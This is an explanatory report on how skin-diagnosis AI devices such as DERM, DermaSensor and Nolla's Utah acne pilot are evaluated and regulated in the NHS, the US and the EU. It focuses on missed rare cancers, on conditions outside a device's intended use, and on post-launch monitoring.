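*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals. NICE notes that the dermatologists who acted as second readers there overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. DERM caught at least 96% of the known cancers in the study, so most of the patients whose discharges were overturned can't have had cancer. The dermatologists may have been cautious about judging a lesion from a photograph, or recognised conditions that needed treatment but that DERM can't name.

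In reply on second reads, Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by using DERM without them. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read could raise that to about 98%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients had cancer, second reads would then find 30 more cancers, at about £2,000 each plus the 900 appointments. If DERM alone catches 98%, as the company's monitoring data suggest, the gain would be smaller.

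That calculation treats all cancers alike. When a disease is missing from DERM's list, a second reader is the only person on the pathway with specialist knowledge of it. Dermatologists did poorly at naming such diseases in the ISIC comparison, but a second reader only has to notice that the lesion does not look harmless.

Skin Analytics also argues that the present system misses cancers when GPs refer patients. It told NICE that GPs send a third of high-risk skin cancers to routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to 12 months. If DERM frees enough of dermatologists' time to shorten those lists, it could lead to earlier treatment for more cancers than it misses. This is the company's best argument, but NICE still lists the time saving as unproven.

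The company says it can automatically send patients with black or brown skin to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. People with these skin tones make up 2% to 4% of patients, so the extra work is small. The company also stresses that NICE's recommendations are guidance, which trusts can consider locally.

### How missed cancers come to light

A sensitivity of 98% is based only on cancers that somebody eventually diagnosed. When DERM flags a lesion, a dermatologist reviews it and may order a biopsy, which gives Skin Analytics a firm diagnosis. The company charges £35.90 per referral instead of £38.20 to trusts that share their biopsy results. When DERM clears a patient, there is usually no biopsy result to show whether the discharge was wrong.

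Second reads have partly filled this gap, because a dermatologist who disagrees with DERM can send the patient for tests. This is probably how Edge Health could identify the 40 melanomas that DERM had cleared. As trusts stop using second reads, they will lose this evidence, and DERM's measured sensitivity could rise even if DERM gets no better.

Confirmed outcomes are incomplete. Thomas and colleagues had them for 8,571 lesions from their 14,500 cases. NICE found that only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions in the company's NHS data were assessed by a recent version of DERM in hospital services and had final outcomes suitable for calculating sensitivity.

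The software also changes while researchers measure it. In a commentary on the Thomas study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that Skin Analytics had modified the algorithm partway through. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for the company, defended real-world monitoring in their *Response*, citing evidence that AI devices can perform worse in practice than in trials. The changes have continued, as Edge Health's figures come from version 3 onwards and the company's current instructions cover version 5. After each update, the number of rare cancers on which the current version has been tested starts again from zero.

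After discharge, the main safeguard is the patient coming back if there is a problem. Edge Health found 24 lesions for which patients returned after a DERM assessment and discharge by a dermatologist. Eleven were cancers: six basal cell carcinomas, four squamous cell carcinomas and a melanoma. Some of these may have been harmless at the first visit and changed later. The patients returned after 16 months on average.

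The true number of returns is probably higher. Edge Health's data cover only 21 months, so most patients had little time to come back within that period. Others may have gone to a different hospital. Sixteen months is a long delay for an aggressive tumour such as Merkel cell carcinoma, particularly for a patient whose letter describes the lump as benign.

Clinicians can report harm from DERM's errors through the UK regulator's Yellow Card scheme, and an independent body reviews the company's safety reports as part of DERM's Class III CE mark, the certification for the highest-risk medical devices. Both channels depend on someone first connecting a later diagnosis to the earlier discharge.

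A more reliable method would be to match every discharged patient against the national cancer registry, which records skin cancers whichever hospital diagnoses them. Analysts could then count, by type, the cancers that appeared at the same place on the body within, say, two years. This would find rare cancers that neither DERM nor the patient had recognised in time. NICE names the registry as a possible source of data for its review but does not require the company to use it.

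## How US and EU rules treat conditions a device was not tested on

Skin Analytics' warning that DERM does not screen for Merkel cell carcinoma matters legally as well as medically. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve medical software only for its intended use, which the maker defines by stating what the device is for, which patients it suits and who may operate it. The maker must show that the device is safe and works for that use.

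The evidence for a device therefore usually does not cover diseases outside its intended use, and US and EU law addresses those diseases mainly through warnings in the instructions.

### Why a model with hundreds of answers is hard to approve

Regulating a device by its intended use works well when the device measures one thing. The maker of a blood glucose meter, for example, can test it on people with low, normal and high readings. If a model can name 400 skin conditions, each name is in effect a separate claim. Showing that the error rate for one condition is below 5% takes 59 cases with no errors, so testing all 400 would take 23,600 confirmed cases. Some of these diseases are very rare. Stevens-Johnson syndrome/toxic epidermal necrolysis (SJS/TEN) affects two to seven people per million each year, which is only about 700 to 2,400 new cases a year in the whole United States.

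Zero-shot models add a second difficulty, because the user can change the list of possible answers. If a company sold a model like DermFM-Zero with an open text box, a doctor could type "glomus tumour" and get a result for a condition the company had never tested. The regulator would have to decide whether the company had intended that use. The company could avoid the question by locking the list, but would then lose the main advantage of zero-shot classification for rare diseases.

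Intended use also depends on what the maker claims, which may differ from how people use the product. A company that sells a general chatbot without promoting it for diagnosis may have no medical device to register, even if thousands of customers send it pictures of their moles. In the United States, doctors may also use an authorised device outside its intended use. An exclusion on the label restricts the company's advertising much more than it restricts how doctors use the device.

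### Why US law treats image software as a medical device

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The exemption covers programs that advise health professionals who can check the reasons for the advice, but not programs that analyse medical images. A program that suggests diagnoses from a typed description of a rash could therefore be exempt, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates one that works from a photograph. The distinction makes some sense, since a doctor can look up a guideline that a program cites but can't trace how a neural network classified a photograph as benign.

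The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Most class II devices need only a 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no such predecessor, the maker can use the De Novo route, and the FDA's decision then sets the rules for later devices of the same type.

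### DermaSensor's permitted patients and lesions

In January 2024, the FDA authorised through its De Novo route DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. The device shines white light into a lesion through a fibre-optic tip and measures how much comes back at each wavelength. An algorithm then compares the pattern with those of known cancers, without using an image model. The result is either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10.

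The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, sets narrow limits:

- The patient must be 40 or older.
- The doctor must already suspect melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, so the device is not for screening.
- The result may only help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist.
- The device is not for lesions on the palms, soles, genitals, ears or mucosal surfaces, under the nails or within a centimetre of the eye, nor for scars, tattoos, sunburned skin or lesions that a doctor has already biopsied.

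The main study took place at 22 primary care sites, 18 in the United States and four in Australia. Doctors scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions without seeing the device's result, then biopsied all of them.

| Device result | Cancer or severely atypical mole | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate Further | 214 | 1,074 |
| Monitor | 10 | 281 |

DermaSensor had a sensitivity of 95.5% (214 of 224) and a specificity of 20.7% (281 of 1,355). Primary care doctors had 83.0% and 54.2% on the same lesions. The device caught more cancers than the doctors did, but it flagged 82% of the lesions it scanned. The company reports that 3.4% of lesions with a "Monitor" result (10 of 291) were cancer.

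These figures are more reliable than the ones for DERM because every lesion had a biopsy, whereas with DERM a discharged patient's cancer may never be recorded. The results for melanoma alone are less reassuring, since the device caught only 24 of 29 melanomas.

The device is authorised only for people aged 40 or over, which is an example of how intended use can follow the evidence. The study enrolled adults aged 22 and over. In the 20-to-40 group, the device flagged five of seven melanomas and severely atypical moles, compared with 37 of 41 in people aged 40 or over. Seven lesions are too few to show whether the device works in younger people, or whether it works worse for them than for older people.

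### What the label does about rare cancers

The decision summary states that DermaSensor "has not been tested on rare skin cancer types" and should not be used on lesions that suggest one. The training set had 688 examples of melanoma, severely atypical moles and the two common carcinomas, and six examples of all other cancers combined. The main study's table of biopsy diagnoses has no row for any of these other cancers. The training set also had no examples of dermatitis, acne, rosacea or insect bites, which the summary lists as look-alikes of the two carcinomas.

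However, the warning protects the patients who need it least. Suppose two people each have a Merkel cell carcinoma. The first patient's doctor suspects a rare cancer, so the label forbids the scan, but this patient was going to a specialist anyway. The second patient's doctor mistakes the lump for a basal cell carcinoma. That makes the lesion "suggestive of" a cancer on the list, so the scan is within the intended use, and a "Monitor" result could persuade the doctor to wait.

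DermaSensor's low specificity gives the second patient some accidental protection. If it flagged Merkel cell carcinomas only as often as benign lesions, it would still flag about 79% of them. A device that flagged fewer benign lesions would probably protect this patient less.

The FDA also checked that users understood the label. In a simulated trial, all 30 participants, half of them primary care doctors, could identify the device's permitted uses and its exclusions. They could therefore remember the rule about rare cancers, but the trial doesn't show whether they could recognise one.

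The FDA required the company to test DermaSensor further after launch, in patients representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the original studies. This testing is needed because the main study included only 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles in people with the three darkest skin types. But the requirement covers types of patient, not types of cancer, so the company can meet it without scanning any rare tumours.

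### The FDA's 2026 rules for dermatologists' devices

A second set of rules covers devices for doctors trained in skin cancer. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), published in the Federal Register in March and effective 24 April, moves two older types of device from class III to class II. One is MelaFind, which photographed lesions under several wavelengths of light, and the other is Nevisense, which measures electrical resistance in the skin. Dermatology Times reports that Nevisense has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34% for melanoma, and that an earlier device, evidently MelaFind, left the market after a specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies.

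The change was contentious. When an FDA advisory panel met in July 2022, most members thought there was too little information to write adequate rules for class II. The FDA disagreed, partly because dermatologists use these devices only as a second source of information on lesions they already find suspicious, and it added several requirements in response. Makers must now:

- show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it
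- show at least 90% sensitivity for "lesions with high metastatic potential", or justify a lower figure
- have representative users, such as dermatologists, choose the test lesions
- justify the number and range of look-alike ("mimic") lesions for each diagnosis
- state on the label which patients supplied the training data, and for which groups the device is not validated
- collect data after launch, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

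The rule on look-alikes comes closest to covering diseases outside the device's list, because a reviewer can ask why a test of basal cell carcinoma detection includes no scars or eczema. But the FDA does not set a minimum number or name diseases the test must include.

A device could meet the 90% rule while missing every case of a rare cancer, because the rule pools all lesions with high metastatic potential. DERM's published figures have the same limitation. Merkel cell carcinoma spreads readily, so it could count as one of these lesions if a maker included it. The required subgroup analysis is by age, body site, skin type and other clinical factors, so it may not reveal that a device missed a particular cancer.

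The order also does not cover general screening or triage, and the FDA would need more data before allowing these devices for either use. A system that discharges patients without a dermatologist, as DERM can in the NHS, would therefore need a separate application in the United States.

### Changing a device after approval

The rules make it harder for a maker to add a missing disease to its device than to improve accuracy on the diseases already listed. A significant change to a class II device, or a major change in its intended use, requires a new 510(k). Since 2022, US law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan. In its application, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan once. Changes that follow the plan then need no new application.

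Suppose a company's device recognises melanoma and two carcinomas. Its plan could allow yearly retraining on new images of these three cancers, with a fixed test that each version must pass. Adding Merkel cell carcinoma would normally require its own evidence and a new review, because it would be a claim about a new disease. This requirement is reasonable, since ten or twenty images may be enough to train a model to give the new diagnosis but too few to measure how often that diagnosis is correct. But it also means that the easiest updates to approve are those that add no missing diseases.

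The FDA also notes that MelaFind and Nevisense have fixed algorithms. A device that kept learning from its patients would very likely raise new safety questions, which would rule out the 510(k) route with these devices as predicates. A foundation model with frozen weights is also fixed, so its size alone would not disqualify it.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI devices describe their training and test data, report accuracy by subgroup and plan how to monitor the device after launch. FDA guidance is not binding.

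None of the three skin devices that the FDA describes in these decisions is a foundation model. In radiology, the company Aidoc obtained clearance in 2025 for software built on one, but only for flagging suspected rib fractures on CT scans. A dermatology foundation model would probably first reach the US market in the same way, as the underlying model in a device that answers one question. The broad pretraining would help the device with that question, but the authorisation would not cover the other conditions the network had learned.

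### Utah's acne pilot

Utah, by contrast, suspends some of its own rules for one company at a time. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists it with two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans.

Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes the process. An adult patient downloads an app, proves their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physicians check the results in three stages:

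| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

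The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical products (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

These limits reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis, because an unnecessary acne cream is much less dangerous than an unnecessary course of tablets. But they do not control who uses the app. People choose it because they believe they have acne, and some of them will have rosacea, infected hair follicles or, occasionally, a basal cell carcinoma on the nose that looks like a spot that won't heal. Referring patients with severe acne does not help those whose problem is mild and isn't acne, and they might use the cream for months before seeing a doctor.

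Nolla's technology may well have learned to recognize these conditions. Athletech News reports that the company trained it on more than a million dermatology cases covering 1,600 conditions, and that in Norway it flagged thousands of suspicious lesions for follow-up. If the Utah app uses this ability to turn away people without acne, the gap is much smaller than if it only grades severity. The questionnaire could also screen out some of these people.

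Meeting the safety targets would not show that the system handles unlisted diseases safely. Suppose three of the first 100 patients have rosacea and the system prescribes acne cream to all three. The two physicians would block those prescriptions, but agreement would still be 97%, above the target, even though the system had failed on every patient with an unlisted disease. In the third stage, each prescription has a one in ten chance of review. If the system misdiagnosed ten patients with look-alike diseases, there would be about a one in three chance (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35) that none of their prescriptions would be reviewed. Those patients could still message a physician through the app for free or report a side effect.

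The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) works somewhat like a statement of intended use, in that the company may use the waiver only for the services in its own proposal. The agreement runs for 12 months from launch and is not a state endorsement. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for medical harm.

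Utah can waive only its own law. The agreement leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permissions. An app that grades acne from a face scan analyses images, so it seems to fall within the federal definition of a device. It is uncertain how firmly the FDA will apply that definition. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot, but that system only renewed existing prescriptions.

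Utah is also considering permanent rules. On 24 November its AI office published draft language for the 2027 legislative session, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft, which is still open for comment, has three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, which means review of that patient's result before the patient receives it. Nolla's three stages seem to match these classes in order. The scheme regulates how much a human checks, and a check before the prescription is issued is also the best chance to notice that the patient doesn't have acne.

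### European device classes and clinical evidence

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the term "intended purpose", which covers what the maker says on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation. The class of diagnostic software depends on how much damage a wrong decision could do:

| If a decision based on the software could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm | III |
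| Serious harm or a surgical operation | IIb |
| Less than that | IIa |

A system that sends people home could cause a death by missing a melanoma, which is consistent with DERM being in class III. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body, rather than a central agency like the FDA, has to assess the device before the maker can apply the CE mark.

Under the EU regulation, the maker must support a device's intended purpose with clinical evidence. For class III devices, it must normally run clinical investigations, and it also publishes a summary that includes the indications, exclusions and clinical results. As in the United States, the required evidence depends on the stated purpose, so the maker does not have to test the device on diseases it leaves out of that purpose.

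EU rules require makers to keep collecting clinical data after a device's launch, partly to find systematic misuse or use outside the intended purpose. If clinics regularly photographed rashes with a device meant for moles, the maker would be expected to notice and respond. But a single patient with a rare cancer that everyone took for a mole would not show up as misuse.

Software from Legit.Health, a company founded in Bilbao in 2020, has a broader purpose than finding skin cancer. Euronews' *La inteligencia artificial nacida en España que mejora el diagnóstico dermatológico* (2026) describes it as helping dermatologists with diagnosis and measuring how severe a disease is. Under the EU rule, software of this kind is at least class IIa.

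The diagnostic and severity-scoring functions fail differently on an unlisted disease. A dermatologist can reject a wrong diagnosis suggested by the software, but the severity score assumes the diagnosis is correct. If a patient with mycosis fungoides is misdiagnosed with psoriasis, the software could return a psoriasis score at every visit, and a small fall in the score could make the treatment appear to be working. The company's founder told Euronews that the software helps most in the hardest cases. That may be true of difficult examples of diseases it was trained on, but it may not apply to diseases it was not trained on.

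### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act adds duties to those in the device rules. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment, so most diagnostic skin software qualifies. The maker will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and known limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. Oversight includes making users aware that they may rely too much on the system's answers, a tendency that Tschandl and colleagues measured in clinicians.

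The EU AI Act's data requirements are its most important rules for missing conditions. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the developer must look for gaps that could prevent compliance. These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, so if a device is meant to recognise three cancers, the absence of a fourth from its data may not count as a gap.

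None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation is the main protection for patients in the EU.

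### Options for regulators

Five measures could reduce the risk from diseases that a device cannot name or has not been tested on. Some are already law, at least in part.

| Measure | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list of uses | Law | Law |
| Mandatory abstention | Not required | Not required |
| Tests on excluded diseases | Partly law for dermatologists' devices, which need a justified range of look-alikes | Not required |
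| Published pretraining contents | Partly law for the same devices, whose labels must describe the patients in the training data | Partly law for general-purpose AI models, whose makers publish a summary |
| Reporting after launch | Law, though the FDA can waive studies | Law |

A narrow list of diseases makes testing practical, since a maker can collect several hundred confirmed cases of three cancers. It also helps users remember what the device is for. But patients with unlisted diseases still come to the clinic, so a narrow list is safe only if something else identifies them.

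**Mandatory abstention** would require every device to be able to withhold a result. It is the only measure here that acts while a patient with an unlisted disease is being assessed. The main objection is that current detectors, including Google's, miss too many unlisted conditions and refer too many other patients. Without a minimum standard, a maker could comply by adding a filter for blurred pictures, but probably no current device would meet a high standard. A more practical rule would require a second read before the system discharges anyone, as NICE already advises for patients with black or brown skin, though this would use up some of the time saved.

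Tests on excluded diseases would show how a device fails before it reaches patients. Regulators could choose a short panel of dangerous look-alikes, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, skin lymphoma and melanoma under the nail, and require makers to publish how often the device classifies each one as harmless. The device would not need to name the disease. With 30 cases and no misses, a maker could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%. Such images can be found, since the evaluation of SkinGPT-X used 115 cases of Merkel cell carcinoma, which would lower that limit to about 2.6% if none were missed.

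Makers could fairly object that a panel of ten diseases leaves out hundreds of others, and that they would soon train on whatever the panel contained. Regulators could keep the images private, much as the organisers of the 2019 ISIC contest kept their labels secret, and change some of the diseases each year. They would also have to make clear that a good result on the panel does not add those diseases to the device's intended use. Of the measures that are not yet law, the panel seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

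If developers published the contents of their pretraining data, outsiders could work out which diseases to test. The DermaSensor summary lists training lesions by diagnosis, including the categories with none, but that set had only about 2,300 lesions with diagnoses. PanDerm's two million images have no diagnoses to publish, many come from private clinics, and companies will argue that the contents are a trade secret. The EU's summaries for general-purpose models mostly describe where the data came from, so they are little help in finding out whether the data included glomus tumours. A published list can also mislead, because a device may still recognise a disease badly even if it appeared in pretraining.

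Reporting after launch is the only measure that covers diseases nobody thought to test. Under EU law, makers must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. In the United States, a false negative from DermaSensor would count as an adverse event in real use, according to the FDA's summary. Both systems, like DERM's safety reports, miss a case unless someone connects a later cancer to the device's earlier result. US law requires hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries but exempts doctors' offices, where most DermaSensor scans take place. Recording the device's result in the patient's notes would make it easier to link a later cancer to that result, and would allow the same matching against cancer registries that could reveal DERM's missed cancers.
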